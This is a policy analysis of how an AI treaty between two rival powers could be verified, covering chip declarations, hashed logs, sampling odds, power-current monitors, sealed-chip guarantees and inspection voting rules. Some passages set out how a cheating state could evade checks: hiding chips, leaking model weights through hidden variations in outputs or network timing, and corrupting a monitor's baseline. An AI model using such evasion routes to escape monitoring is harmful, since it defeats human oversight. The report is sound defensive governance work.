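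The teams also reached different conclusions about AI from the same database. Andersson Sundén and colleagues want a multilateral treaty with a purpose-built inspectorate. Chennery and colleagues would start with governments overseeing AI laboratories under bilateral arrangements and prepare for an international body later. The data fit both proposals because they do not show which kind of inspector catches more violations.

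### Three proposals for AI

Andersson Sundén and colleagues propose a new organisation modelled on the OPCW, with three layers of checks. A global monitoring network would first collect data on power grids, chip exports and the use of cloud services, and any information operators volunteered. Inspectors would then visit the largest sites routinely, and others when the data looked odd or a state asked for a visit. The third layer is a right to carry out challenge inspections, which certain anomalies would trigger automatically, without any state having to accuse another. The emphasis on remote monitoring has a precedent, since institutional inspectors in the database use it eight to nine times as often as party-on-party inspectors do.

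Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, examines 24 tools that the IAEA already uses and leaves aside the question of a new organisation. The agency compares what states report with what its inspectors find and what it learns from other sources, so a false report would have to match the other evidence to go unnoticed. Krawec looks for an AI equivalent of each tool and asks how hard it would be to build, who would have to cooperate, whether anyone would want it and how soon it could work.

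Krawec discusses three tools in detail and rates a public database of open information on AI the most feasible. The IAEA's version gathers news, scientific papers and company announcements twice a day, and analysts then confirm or discard each item. Researchers could build one for AI without permission. She rates the feasibility of voluntary reports by developers as medium, since companies would have to agree to them. She rates compulsory lists of all the hardware in each data centre as low, because she thinks they need a central body with the power to demand them.

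Her ratings measure how easy each tool would be to introduce. Rating the tools by how much they would help enforce a cap on training would almost reverse the order. Comparing a hardware list with the suppliers' records would have revealed that B had declared 370,000 chips and received 400,000, while a news database would not. Such a list does not always need a central body. Under START, the two sides exchanged the numbers, types and locations of their weapons and then checked each other's figures. A and B could do the same with chips.

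That exchange would be the basis of reciprocal inspection, in which A's officials check B's data centres and B's officials check A's. Each power would get reports from its own officials, and both already employ engineers who understand the largest AI systems. They could also copy some legal language from the Cold War. The database has ten treaty clauses that forbid interference with national monitoring, such as satellites, and seven that forbid concealment, all in bilateral agreements. A promise not to disguise data centres from satellites would demand little of A and B and would make small hidden sites somewhat harder to run.

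But A would learn much less from watching the gates of a data centre than INF inspectors learned at Votkinsk. A missile has to leave the factory on a railcar. Chips can train a forbidden model without anything passing through the gate, and the finished model can leave over a cable. Resident inspectors at a data centre could count the chips going in and out but could not tell what the chips were doing. Gate monitoring would work better at the plants that make the chips, where the product is a physical object that inspectors can count. In the example of A and B, those plants are in the two chip-making guarantor states, which would have to agree to host the inspectors.

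### Hiring people who could work at an AI company

Andersson Sundén and colleagues write that IAEA and OPCW inspectors earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at leading AI companies earn $500,000 to $3 million. They give no source for these figures, but a large gap is plausible. If an AI inspectorate hired 100 such engineers at $1 million each, their pay would exceed the OPCW's entire budget of about $91 million.

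That would still be affordable, since $100 million is little more than 1 per cent of the $8 billion that B's 400,000 chips would cost at $20,000 each. Most inspection work also doesn't need a leading AI engineer. At Votkinsk, the contractor Hughes Technical Services Company supplied 23 people, including electronics technicians, linguists, physician assistants and chefs, while a small group of military officers led the team and dealt with the Soviet officials. An AI inspectorate with 80 technicians paid $120,000 each and 20 specialists paid $1 million each would have a payroll of about $30 million. The technicians could count chips, read delivery records and check seals, and the specialists could examine anything that looked suspicious.

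An inspectorate may find it harder to keep good staff than to pay them. The OPCW (2025) limits most professional staff to seven years of service. Its leadership has complained that this makes it difficult to maintain the right mix of skills, and in March 2025 member states agreed that it could rehire former staff for up to 20 posts at a time. In an AI inspectorate, a fixed term would suit machine-learning specialists, whose knowledge goes out of date quickly, much better than field inspectors, who get better at spotting false records with practice.

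Specialists could also inspect part-time, as ABACC's inspectors seem to, and keep their skills current in their main jobs. But an inspector who hopes to return to an AI company has a reason not to offend it, so the treaty would need to bar people from inspecting past or likely future employers. Reciprocal inspection makes recruitment easier, because A's government could borrow engineers from A's own AI companies. It also worsens the conflict of interest, since those are the people B would least want near its models.

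Krawec's database would need the fewest specialists. IAEA analysts spend between five minutes and an hour a day on their own database. The three-layer design would need many more specialists, since somebody has to decide whether an unusual pattern of power use was caused by a training run or a heatwave.

### Keeping up with new technology

Andersson Sundén and colleagues estimate that AI capabilities change in cycles of 6 to 24 months. By contrast, the chemical weapons inspection rules of 1997 still largely work. Setting up inspections can take a whole AI cycle. At Votkinsk, for example, the railcar scanner was still not working a year after the INF Treaty took effect.

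Two parties on good terms can at least revise their procedures quickly. In December 1989, about 18 months into the treaty, the Americans and Soviets agreed to reduce from 3.68 to 3.25 metres one of the lengths that Soviet inspectors at Magna used to identify suspicious cargo.

The IAEA moves more slowly, as its *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025) shows. A project to make its inspection plans for different states more consistent ran from 2019 to 2023. In 2005 its board replaced an outdated agreement for states with little nuclear material, but 13 states still had the old version 20 years later because each had to accept the change separately. An AI treaty with many members should let a technical committee update inspection methods for everyone at once, leaving only the limits to governments. Otherwise, inspectors using the three-layer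 design would soon be looking for signs of an earlier generation of models.

Some of Krawec's tools would stay useful longer than others. A list of chips still helps when training methods change, but a company's voluntary report on its safety tests may not.

### Inspecting chips with civilian uses

The OPCW and the IAEA both know how to inspect things that are usually harmless. The OPCW inspects industry because ordinary chemicals can become weapons, and the IAEA spends most of its effort on civilian nuclear power. Andersson Sundén and colleagues therefore overstate the contrast when they argue that AI is harder to inspect than chemical weapons because sarin has no civilian use, while the same group of chips can train a medical model or a cyberweapon.

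A bigger difference is how quickly existing facilities can be turned to forbidden uses. The IAEA estimates how long a state would need to get from its present facilities to material for a bomb, and inspects more often where that time is short. It treats anything up to two years as "near term". An operator can switch AI chips from serving customers to forbidden training almost at once, so by the IAEA's standard every large data centre would be in the most urgent group.

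Inspectors could instead decide how often to visit based on how long a forbidden run would take. At the rate assumed earlier, a site with 10,000 H100s would take about 290 days to reach 10²⁶ operations, and a site with 100,000 would take about 29. Inspectors who visited the larger site every two weeks and the smaller one every three months would be there at least once during any forbidden run that used the whole site. Linked sites would have to count as one, or an operator could split the work among them. Even then, inspectors would have to tell training from inference when they arrived.

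Civilian use also affects which inspectors are acceptable. A commercial data centre may hold the records of banks and hospitals from dozens of countries whose governments have not agreed to let A's or B's officials in. Those governments would probably accept an international inspector more readily. Krawec's hardware lists avoid much of this problem because they describe the machines rather than the customers' data, but they do not show what the machines are used for.

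For A and B, a version of the ABACC system would be better than relying only on each other's inspectors or only on international ones. A's inspectors would visit B's data centres and B's would visit A's, each time with staff from the international inspectorate. A would hear directly from experts it trusts, and the five guarantors would have a report from somebody other than the accuser. The treaty should oblige both countries to keep admitting the international staff even if they quarrel and send each other's inspectors home. B could still refuse, as Iran did, but it would then be defying the inspectorate and its other members as well as A.

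## How can outsiders check AI work without learning its secrets?

B may turn away any inspector, whether from A or an international body, if A could learn something from the visit to use against B. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that this risk is the main obstacle to arms control. Inspectors must see enough to reassure A that B is complying, but A may learn from the same access how to defeat B. When this transparency-security trade-off is severe, no level of inspection satisfies both sides, and they keep arming even though a limit would leave both better off.

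Their model sets two conditions for a deal. First, A must be likely enough to catch cheating that B wouldn't expect to gain from it, so inspectors have to make up for whatever A's satellites and spies would miss. Second, A must not learn so much from the inspectors that it would gain more by breaking the deal and exploiting what it knows.

Coe and Vaynman trace the trade-off through three periods that account for almost 40 per cent of the world's arming over two centuries. After the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq obstructed the most intrusive inspections because it expected the United States to use them to help overthrow Saddam Hussein, not because it had weapons to hide. Other governments were never sure that its weapons programmes had ended, which contributed to the 2003 war. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections that might have exposed its military weaknesses, while France would not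 accept limits without inspections. The most successful agreement of those years covered only large warships, which governments could count through espionage. The United States and the Soviet Union likewise mostly limited weapons that each could monitor on its own.

A government that doesn't want a limit can also use secrecy as an excuse, so official objections to inspection may make the trade-off look more decisive than it was. Secrecy also doesn't rule out every intrusive deal. In a 2026 book, Vaynman argues that political upheaval, such as a change of leader, can lead rivals who expect deception to take a calculated risk on intensive verification.

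A limit on large data centres could be checked from outside, like the warship limits, because satellites can find the buildings. A cap on training is harder to check this way, because a building looks the same whatever its chips compute. Letting A look inside is also riskier for B than showing it a missile, because an inspector could copy a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, and leave with the model itself.

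### A green light and nothing else

An intermediary that both rivals trusted could examine all of one side's AI work and tell the other only "compliant" or "not compliant". Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, consider this ideal but think it would be extremely hard to find an intermediary that all the major powers would trust. Nuclear researchers had the same problem and tried to build a machine to fill that role.

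In 2007 Britain and Norway began developing an information barrier, a device that takes secret measurements from a detector and shows an inspector only whether an object has passed a test. An inspector who saw inside a nuclear warhead might learn how to build one, so a treaty on dismantling warheads would need such a device. NORSAR (2012), a Norwegian research foundation, describes the goal as a robust, simple and relatively inexpensive way to check what a sealed container holds. The UK-Norway Initiative (2010) reported the first field test, in which the two countries tried two prototypes at a mock dismantlement facility in Norway in June 2009. Norway played a state with nuclear weapons and Britain an inspecting state without them, the reverse of their real positions.

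*The United Kingdom-Norway Initiative*, a later progress report by the initiative, says the barrier tests whether the ratio of plutonium-239 to plutonium-240 is above an agreed threshold. Weapons plutonium has a high ratio, so a real warhead should pass, but so would a lump of the same metal that had never been in a warhead. Inspectors therefore also need a chain of custody, an unbroken record of where each container has been.

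The two countries designed the barrier together so that each could check the design. The host worries that the barrier will store or transmit the measurements, and the inspector worries that the host has rigged it to show green every time.

Even yes-or-no answers can leak a secret if the inspector chooses the questions. If A could ask whether B's largest training run exceeded any number A chose, ten answers would narrow the possible range to about a thousandth of its original width (2¹⁰ = 1,024). A treaty would have to fix the threshold in advance and restrict how often anyone could change it.

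Later exercises give only modest encouragement, and no player in them risked losing a real secret to a real rival. *Review of the U.S.-U.K. Warhead Monitored Dismantlement Exercise* (Hauck and Russell, 2016) describes how the United States and Britain played two fictional nuclear states in 2010 and 2011 and negotiated which equipment to use and how to use it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Human Factors in Verifying Warhead Dismantlement* concludes that the players' confidence in the process "could be easily disrupted". The *Walkthrough Exercise Summary* from IPNDV, a partnership of states with and without nuclear weapons, is more hopeful. It reports that participants thought barriers and inspection procedures offered a path forward, although tough challenges remained.

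### One check, step by step

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative points out that an inspector in the same room as a computer "can learn essentially nothing" about its computations without special tools. An inspector who can read B's code and data, however, learns far too much. In *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) propose a solution between these extremes that uses hashes. A hash is a short string that a computer calculates from a file. Changing one letter of the file produces a different hash, and nobody can practically reconstruct the file from the hash. Once B has given A the hash of a record, A can prove it if B alters the record, but A can't use the hash to read it.

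A full check of one data centre would go like this:

1. B logs everything its chips do. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, suggest a format for AI companies in which an entry can show the chip-hours, the type of chip and work, the user, the model and the data.
2. B commits to the log by sending A a hash of each entry.
3. Network taps, devices that intercept what passes along a cable, calculate hashes of all the traffic entering or leaving the data centre and send only those hashes to A. B keeps the original traffic.
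4. A picks hashes at random, and B sends the matching originals to a separate facility that both sides trust.
5. The facility confirms that the originals fit the hashes, repeats the computation and compares the result with the one B recorded.
6. A learns whether the sample passed.

The taps create the same mutual suspicion as the nuclear box. Cankaya and colleagues deal with this by not requiring either side to trust the other's processors. An optical splitter on the fibre that carries the hashes to A gives B an identical copy of the signal, so B can see that only the hashes are leaving.

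B might also try to smuggle out results by varying the spare fields in network messages or the time between messages. A gateway at the edge of the data centre therefore overwrites those fields with random numbers and releases messages on a fixed schedule. To produce the random numbers, A and B each commit to a number, then both reveal their numbers and combine them, so neither can control the outcome.

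### How many records to check

Re-running everything could take a second data centre as large as the first. A sample is enough because B doesn't know which records A will choose. If a fraction f of the records is false and A checks n of them at random, the chance of finding at least one false record is

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ.

If 1 per cent of the records are false, checking 300 at random gives about a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one false record (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95). The total number of records hardly matters as long as it is much larger than the sample.

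| Share of records that are false | Chance that 300 checks find one | Checks needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | Nearly 100% | 29 |
| 1% | 95% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 26% | About 3,000 |
| 0.01% | 3% | About 30,000 |

These odds depend on what counts as a record. If B logged a nine-month forbidden run as a single job among a million customer requests, 300 checks would have only a 0.03 per cent chance of finding it. A should therefore sample by chip-hour, so that jobs using more computing are more likely to be checked. In the running example, B has declared 370,000 chips, and 10,000 of them would need about 290 days to reach the cap of 10²⁶ operations. That run would use 2.7 per cent of the chip-hours in that period, and 300 checks would almost certainly find it. Under a stricter cap of 10²⁴, B could break the limit in a month with 1,000 chips, or 0.27 per cent of the month's chip-hours.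 The chance of catching that run would be 56 per cent with 300 checks and about 95 per cent with 1,100.

Honest records can also fail the test, because AI chips may add up long lists of numbers in varying order, and rounding then makes the results differ slightly. If the facility wrongly rejected one honest record in a thousand, 300 checks of honest records would have a 26 per cent chance of producing at least one false alarm. Cankaya and colleagues report that many systems already give exactly the same result when the hardware, software and batch size are the same, and that the Chinese company DeepSeek has published software that achieves this at scale. B would have to log those settings for every job, and the facility would need either the same kind of chip or an exact simulation of it.

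### What a clean sample can miss

Sampling can't find the 30,000 chips missing from B's declaration, because they would not appear in any log. Cankaya and colleagues leave the problem of undeclared chips outside their proposal.

Satellites can help, but it isn't clear how small a site they can find. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that the figure of 10,000 H100-equivalents rests on a single analysis. That analysis shows that observers can find sites of that size, but it doesn't establish the smallest site they could find. Researchers have also done little work on active concealment.

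*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) describes a way to check where a chip is by timing its replies to trusted servers. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a chip that replies within a five-millisecond round trip is at most about 500 kilometres away. This could reveal that a chip has left the country that bought it. It can't locate a chip that doesn't reply, but if thousands of chips didn't reply, A would have good grounds for requesting a visit.

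B could also misuse chips inside a declared site by logging them as idle or broken. The gateway is meant to stop the results of forbidden training from leaving, not to prevent the training itself. But Cankaya and colleagues find a large gap, because small variations in a model's replies can carry hidden data, at about 0.1 bits per token (a word or part of a word). If 200,000 chips each produced 2,000 tokens a second, B could smuggle out 40 million bits a second, enough to remove a one-terabyte model in under three days. This worst case assumes that every chip serves customers at full capacity and that B controls all the replies. Exact re-running would close most of the gap, because B could no longer pass off the variations as rounding errors.

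Outsiders could detect training by measuring the electric current that a chip draws. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) used an external sensor to record an AI chip's current for 23.4 hours. The monitoring software learned only the current patterns of idling and inference, yet it flagged at least 99.9 per cent of the time windows that contained training, including training that Kimpson had disguised in five ways. It also detected all 188 episodes in which training alternated with inference, with a median delay of three seconds.

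The monitor raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. One alarm is too few to establish a rate, but if the same rate held for each of B's 370,000 chips, A would receive about 42,000 false alarms an hour. The monitor also has to learn from a recording that contains only permitted work. If B secretly trains a model during that recording, the monitor can miss later training.

Kimpson's method suits a ban on training better than a cap, because it treats all training as forbidden. Lui (2026), in *Why we shouldn't go all-in for inference-only verification*, similarly distinguishes checking that chips do only inference, which could support a pause, from checking that training stays within a limit, which is arguably harder but lets some training continue. A and B allow runs below 10²⁶ operations, so they need the second kind of check.

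### Six layers of evidence

Every check has gaps, so Baker and colleagues propose combining six largely independent checks, which they call layers. They drew on 18 expert interviews and considered only uses of thousands of chips over several months.

| Layer | Evidence | Main weakness | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | Records of what the chips did | Suppliers may be untrustworthy, and insecure chips may need replacing | Some versions are common, but serious security problems remain |
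| Network taps | Data passing between chips | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware | Needs development |
| Analog sensors | Power use and other physical signals | Probably needs a trusted cluster to re-run work | Needs development |
| Whistleblower programmes | Reports from staff | Depends on how many people know and how loyal they are | Could start soon |
| Interviews with staff | Inconsistent accounts | Accomplices may lie well | Could start soon |
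| National intelligence | Human sources, intercepted signals and hacking | Other states can't easily check the findings | Already in use |

Baker and colleagues think that any one layer could verify compliance alone if states implemented it fully, with the others serving as backup. How much the backup helps depends on whether the layers fail independently. If taps and sensors each missed 30 per cent of violations independently, together they would miss 9 per cent. But both may rely on the same trusted cluster to analyse their data. If there were a 10 per cent chance that B had compromised the cluster and blinded both, they would miss about 18 per cent. Adding a human source helps more than adding a third device that uses the same cluster, because an engineer could still report violations if the cluster were compromised.

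In November 2026, Chinese and Western researchers proposed a simpler division into oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based verification, which they describe as complementary (Shih, Song and colleagues, *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, 2026). Audits, interviews and site visits fit under oversight, re-running a committed record fits under proof, and gateways or modified chips fit under infrastructure.

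This division is useful in negotiations because each approach requires B to accept something different. Oversight puts people on B's premises, proof requires evidence for a particular claim, and infrastructure puts equipment that B doesn't fully control in its data centres. B might agree to prove one claim about one model long before it agrees to permanent equipment. However, cooperation between researchers doesn't commit their governments. Shih and colleagues expect practical arrangements to require more testing and the involvement of officials and industry.

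### A shared data centre or a sealed chip

The facility that re-runs the samples would hold pieces of B's code and data, and some of its customers' messages. *Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, proposes a mutually verified data centre for this work, much like the neutral one in the UN Scientific Advisory Board's brief, which would run computations that keep the underlying data private. B's ordinary data centres would need only narrow-purpose verification hardware, which should be easier to examine than a general-purpose processor.

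Harack and colleagues deliberately make pessimistic assumptions, namely that developers can spread training across many small sites with little loss of efficiency, that algorithms improve quickly, and that a treaty might have to cover secret military and intelligence work. On those assumptions, they judge that states could not verify rules on data-centre computing today but could after five years of serious effort. They expect only limited verification for AI-enabled weapons, even after that effort.

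Petrie and colleagues propose using a second processor as the intermediary. Their flexible hardware-enabled guarantee (flexHEG) seals this processor and an AI chip in a tamper-proof enclosure, where the processor can read everything going in and out of the chip. These processors could add up the operations they count across thousands of chips and sign a statement that a model took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, without revealing the exact number. If anyone interferes with the enclosure, it erases the secret key used for signing, so the chip can no longer produce valid statements. The processor could also enforce rules, which would make it useful to guarantors as well as verifiers.

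FlexHEG still needs people whom both sides trust to approve the design, watch the factory and decide which software updates the processor accepts. Under the proposal, a chip could stop working if it missed a regular update, perhaps every three months, so whoever controlled the updates would have power over every chip. The proposal allows anyone from the chip's owner to a group of states to hold that power. A and B would both need a veto over updates. FlexHEG would cover only chips with the enclosure, so the roughly 20 million existing frontier chips would need to be modified, replaced or checked in some other way.

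### Who builds the equipment and who hosts it

Each side will suspect equipment built by the other. B will fear a hidden flaw that leaks its secrets, and A will fear one that lets B sign false statements. Cankaya and colleagues cite a survey in which Ilhan and colleagues found that no single way of checking chip design and manufacture gives enough assurance against a highly capable attacker. Such an attacker could plant a flaw in a design bought from another firm, alter the materials in a few transistors or swap the chip inside its package, and no software update would repair the damage.

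Joint design and published plans let both sides look for flaws, but they don't prove that the factory followed the plans. A and B could order more devices than they need from one of the chip-making guarantor states and take some apart. If 10 of 100 devices had a recognisable flaw, dismantling 20 at random would find at least one about 90 per cent of the time. If B had rigged only one device, the chance of finding it would be 20 per cent. No single device should therefore be able to hide a violation. Two devices from different makers could check the same traffic, or each side could supply its own processor and watch the other's, as in the gateway design.

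Choosing a host involves a similar trade-off. A facility in one of the guarantor states would look neutral, but B would have to send samples of its code abroad, where the host might also try to steal them. A facility in B could keep the samples in the country, but B could cut the power or expel the foreign staff. A would notice a closure at once, and the treaty could treat it as a violation, whereas B might never discover a theft and could not undo one. A facility in each power, jointly guarded and staffed by the international inspectorate, would therefore be safer than a single neutral site. Harack and colleagues also recommend keeping AI infrastructure away from sensitive sites where possible, so that visitors learn less about anything else.

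### What A and B could use now

Baker and colleagues expect that cheats could probably get round the chip features, taps and sensors until researchers make substantial progress. The gateway is still at the design stage. Cankaya and colleagues think a small team of engineers could build a demonstration device in a few months, but their software simulation handled only 39 million bits a second, and a typical data-centre link carries about 2,600 times as much. Other systems already process traffic at high speed, so the harder test will be withstanding attacks by security specialists. Confidential computing, which protects data while a chip works on it, is available on Nvidia's H100 and Blackwell chips. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative considers it usable today for less sensitive work on a limited scale. Petrie and colleagues are confident that some form of flexHEG is feasible, but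 they expect early versions to compromise on security.

Audited company reports could come sooner. Lifland (2026) proposes in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* that AI companies regularly report how they use their compute and that outside auditors verify the reports. Dean and Larsen estimate that robust auditing could limit the error to about 6 per cent even under strong pressure to cheat. That would be accurate enough to confirm a large shift, such as a company cutting from 66 to 20 per cent the share of compute it spends on making models more capable. But the error would be too large for A and B's cap, because 6 per cent of B's chips is 22,200 chips, enough to perform 10²⁶ operations in about 130 days.

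Immature tools make a treaty more expensive but don't necessarily rule one out. *Recent work on AI workload verification* (David (in Somerville), 2026) argues that a pause on training agreed today would probably mean shutting down data centres and relying on inspectors and satellites, and that better tools would allow the data centres to reopen. A and B could likewise start with chip counts, site visits and a rule that keeps some chips switched off, then relax the rule as new devices pass their tests.

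According to Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*, leading figures from all the major AI companies asked the US government in July 2026 to support the development of these tools. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* suggests testing some of them first on American export controls. That would provide practical experience quickly, but China may be slow to trust a device that the US first used to keep chips from China. A jointly run trial on a small data centre in each country would take longer to arrange, but both sides could try to break the equipment before they had to rely on it.

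## Who decides that a party has cheated, and how fast?

If B's declaration leaves out 30,000 chips, technical staff can report how often a gap that large appears in honest records and whether B let them into the building. But governments have to decide how much doubt to accept, because they live with the consequences of a mistake, and inspectors who made that decision would face pressure to adjust their findings to support it. The first signs of cheating also rarely convince outsiders. As Baker points out, satellite images can be ambiguous and documents from an intelligence agency might be fake, which is why some nuclear agreements let inspectors visit almost any location in a country.

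### Iran's route to the Security Council

IAEA inspectors report through the director general to the Board of Governors, whose 35 member states decide by a majority of the votes cast whether a state has failed to comply. Iran's case took more than four years to get from the first disclosure to Security Council sanctions.

| Date | Event | Type of step |
|---|---|---|
| August 2002 | An exiled opposition group reveals secret sites at Natanz and Arak | Information |
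| June 2003 | The director general reports that Iran failed to meet its safeguards obligations | Technical finding |
| September 2005 | The Board finds non-compliance by 22 votes to 1, with 12 abstentions | Political judgement |
| February 2006 | The Board votes 27 to 3, with 5 abstentions, to report Iran to the Security Council | Political judgement |
| July 2006 | The Security Council demands that Iran stop enriching uranium | Warning |
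| December 2006 | The Security Council imposes its first sanctions | Response |

The technical finding took ten months. The Board then took another 27 months to call the same conduct non-compliance, mainly because Britain, France and Germany were negotiating with Iran and feared that a referral would end the talks. The delay had some benefit, because Iran suspended its enrichment work for much of that time. The Board acted only after Iran restarted uranium conversion in August 2005.

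An AI agreement would need a faster decision. With its 30,000 missing chips, B could finish a forbidden training run in about 96 days, and sixteen such runs in 52 months.

### An inspection that goes ahead unless members stop it

Under Article IX of the Chemical Weapons Convention, a member that suspects another can request a challenge inspection anywhere on the other's territory. It sends the request to the OPCW's director-general and Executive Council at the same time. The director-general checks that the request is complete and notifies the accused state at least 12 hours before the inspectors land. The inspection goes ahead unless the council stops it within 12 hours, which it can do only if it considers the request frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the convention.

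Blocking an inspection takes three-quarters of all 41 council members, or 31 votes, and neither the accuser nor the accused may take part in the decision. If both sit on the council, only 39 members can vote, so the inspection goes ahead if any nine of them decline to block it. The detailed procedure, which the Federation of American Scientists reprints, gives the accused up to 108 hours after the team lands to let it into the site, so entry can come about five days after notice. The accused may also protect secrets unrelated to chemical weapons.

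The council judges compliance only after it has the inspectors' report, so inspectors can collect the facts without waiting for agreement among governments that might hesitate to condemn a state.

The OPCW had still received no request for a challenge inspection by July 2025, and no government appears to have made one since, although there have been occasions for one. The United States repeatedly accused Iran of violating the convention but never asked for an inspection. The United States, Britain and France bombed Syrian sites a week after a suspected chemical attack in the Syrian town of Douma on 7 April 2018. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2019) argues that they should have requested an inspection instead, and questions why they chose one of the targets. In July 2025 Ukraine accused Russia of using chemical weapons, but it asked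 the OPCW to set up a new investigative mechanism instead, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Ukraine Urges Investigation into Alleged Russian Chemical Weapons Use*. That choice made sense because the alleged attacks took place in Ukraine, where it could invite investigators itself.

### Why states hesitate to accuse

An accuser that requests an inspection has to hand over the information behind its suspicion, which may reveal a spy or show how good its satellites are. If the council decides the request was abusive, it can consider making the accuser help pay for the inspection. The accused can also request an inspection in return.

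The risk of a clean report may be the biggest deterrent to accusing another party. Suppose A is 60 per cent sure that B is hiding something at a site, and inspectors would find it half the time if it were there. An inspection then has a 30 per cent chance of finding something and a 70 per cent chance of ending in a clean report. After a clean report, an impartial observer who shared A's original estimate would lower it to 43 per cent (0.3 ÷ 0.7). A would have exposed its sources and weakened its case, even though the accusation was more likely right than wrong when A made it.

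The right may still have deterred some violations, though nobody could observe that effect. But it is a weaker deterrent if a potential cheat expects every government to hesitate to use it.

Syria shows that proof and a majority may not be enough either. An OPCW team found reasonable grounds to believe that Syrian forces had used chemical weapons in March 2017. According to Arms Control Law's *Syria stands formally accused of violating the Chemical Weapons Convention*, the OPCW's council then approved a decision against Syria by 29 votes to 3, with 9 abstentions. Decisions on matters of substance need two-thirds of all council members, or 28 votes, so this one passed with one vote to spare. The finding and the vote both came in 2020, three years after the attacks.

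Wasil and colleagues blame the lack of consequences on the OPCW's limited means of enforcement and on Russia, which used its Security Council veto to protect Syria. SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, reports that OPCW members tried for a decade to bring Syria into compliance and failed. That changed only in 2025, when a new Syrian government promised full cooperation.

### Eight members, six voting rules

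Suppose an eight-member council decides on inspections under A and B's treaty. Its members are A, B, the five guarantor states and the inspectorate's director. A and three guarantors want to inspect a site in B. B and the other two guarantors object, and the director abstains to avoid taking sides.

| Rule | Votes required | Result with 4 for, 3 against and 1 abstaining |
|---|---|---|
| Majority of votes cast | 4 of 7 in favour | Inspection |
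| Majority of all members | 5 of 8 in favour | No inspection |
| Two-thirds of all members | 6 of 8 in favour | No inspection |
| Unanimity | Nobody against | No inspection |
| Goes ahead unless a majority of all members block it | 5 of 8 against | Inspection |
| Goes ahead unless three-quarters of all members block it | 6 of 8 against | Inspection |

The Iran deal used the second rule for disputed inspections. Under that rule, an abstention by the director has the same effect as a vote against inspecting, but under the last two rules it has the effect of a vote in favour. This matters because uneasy governments often abstain, as 12 of the 35 did in the IAEA's vote on Iran and 9 of the 41 in the OPCW's vote on Syria. If the treaty also copied the chemical weapons rule that bars the accuser and the accused from voting, the inspection would go ahead unless all six remaining members voted to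 stop it.

A could request one inspection after another to study B's data centres. An annual limit and a penalty for abuse would help prevent this. If a suspicion is false, an inspection takes up some of B's time and may expose some of its secrets, but an embargo could destroy its AI industry. A and B should therefore let inspections go ahead unless they are blocked, but allow sanctions only if a majority of the other members vote in favour.

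### Starting an inspection without an accuser

The automatic triggers that Andersson Sundén and colleagues propose would remove the need for one party to accuse another. The OPCW has a partial version of this. Its director-general can start an investigation after serious allegations of chemical weapons use, and a team can deploy in under 24 hours, according to the International Peace Institute (2017). But the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (2021) notes that he cannot ask to investigate suspicious activities or facilities on his own authority. This is probably because an attack has victims, while a hidden factory, like a secret training run, gives an official only a suspicion to act on.

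For A and B, the trigger could be a gap of more than 4,000 chips, or 1 per cent, between what suppliers delivered to B and what B declared. A would not have to accuse anybody or reveal a source. The margin would leave room for bookkeeping errors but not for a quick training run, because 4,000 H100s would need about two years to reach 10²⁶ operations. The margin would have to apply to the running total, because otherwise B could hide 3,900 chips every year.

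Signals from power meters or network taps are less clear-cut. If the inspectorate tests 40 large sites every week and each test has a 1 per cent chance of a false alarm, it will get about 21 false alarms a year. MIRI's *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* would allow at most 20 challenge inspections a year in any one country, so false alarms alone would use up the allowance. Requiring two independent signals in the same week would reduce them to about one every five years. If each signal has an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real run in a given week, the pair would have only a 64 per cent chance, but that rises to about 95 per cent within three weeks. The delay is worth accepting if the signals are in fact independent and the run lasts for months.

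Automatic triggers don't remove politics, because governments still have to agree on the numbers that set them off. They also miss evidence that nobody measures, such as a tip from an engineer, so members should keep the right to request an inspection. A trigger should start only an inspection, because if it started an embargo, each false alarm would cause a crisis.

### How a pause runs out of time

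The deadlines for all these steps depend on how quickly a party that cheats can gain a decisive advantage. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause agreed by two countries, a leader and a follower six months behind. Both stop research that makes AI more capable but continue safety research and keep building data centres, so their compute doubles every six months.

If the follower secretly resumes work on the first day, it needs 12 months to reach the leader's frozen position. That is twice its original lag, because about 81 per cent of its progress came from ideas that spread from the leader, and it has less to learn from the leader as the gap closes. If it waits two years before cheating, it starts from the same position with 16 times the compute. Gan assumes that research speed rises only with the square root of compute, so the follower does its own research four times as fast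 and catches up in 5.74 months. The visible gap between the countries has not changed, but the leader has less than half as long to respond.

In Gan's example, each country's payoff is 2.5 if both comply, 1.0 if both race and 3.2 if it cheats and the other doesn't respond in time. Monitoring produces findings at an average rate of m per month, so the chance of catching the follower within a response window of w months is 1 − e⁻ᵐʷ. If the leader catches it, both return to racing. Complying is at least as good as cheating when

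2.5 ≥ 1.0 × (1 − e⁻ᵐʷ) + 3.2 × e⁻ᵐʷ, which means mw ≥ ln(2.2/1.5) ≈ 0.383.

Monitoring lowers each country's payoff by 27m. A country gains 1.5 by cooperating rather than racing, so it will accept monitoring only if m is at most 1.5/27, or about 0.0556. The two conditions can both hold only if the window is at least 0.383/0.0556 ≈ 6.89 months.

| Month of the pause | Response window in months | Findings per month needed to deter cheating | Can cooperation hold? |
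|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.0319 | Yes |
| 6 | 10.25 | 0.0374 | Yes |
| 12 | 8.61 | 0.0445 | Yes |
| 18 | 7.10 | 0.0539 | Yes |
| 24 | 5.74 | 0.0667 | No |

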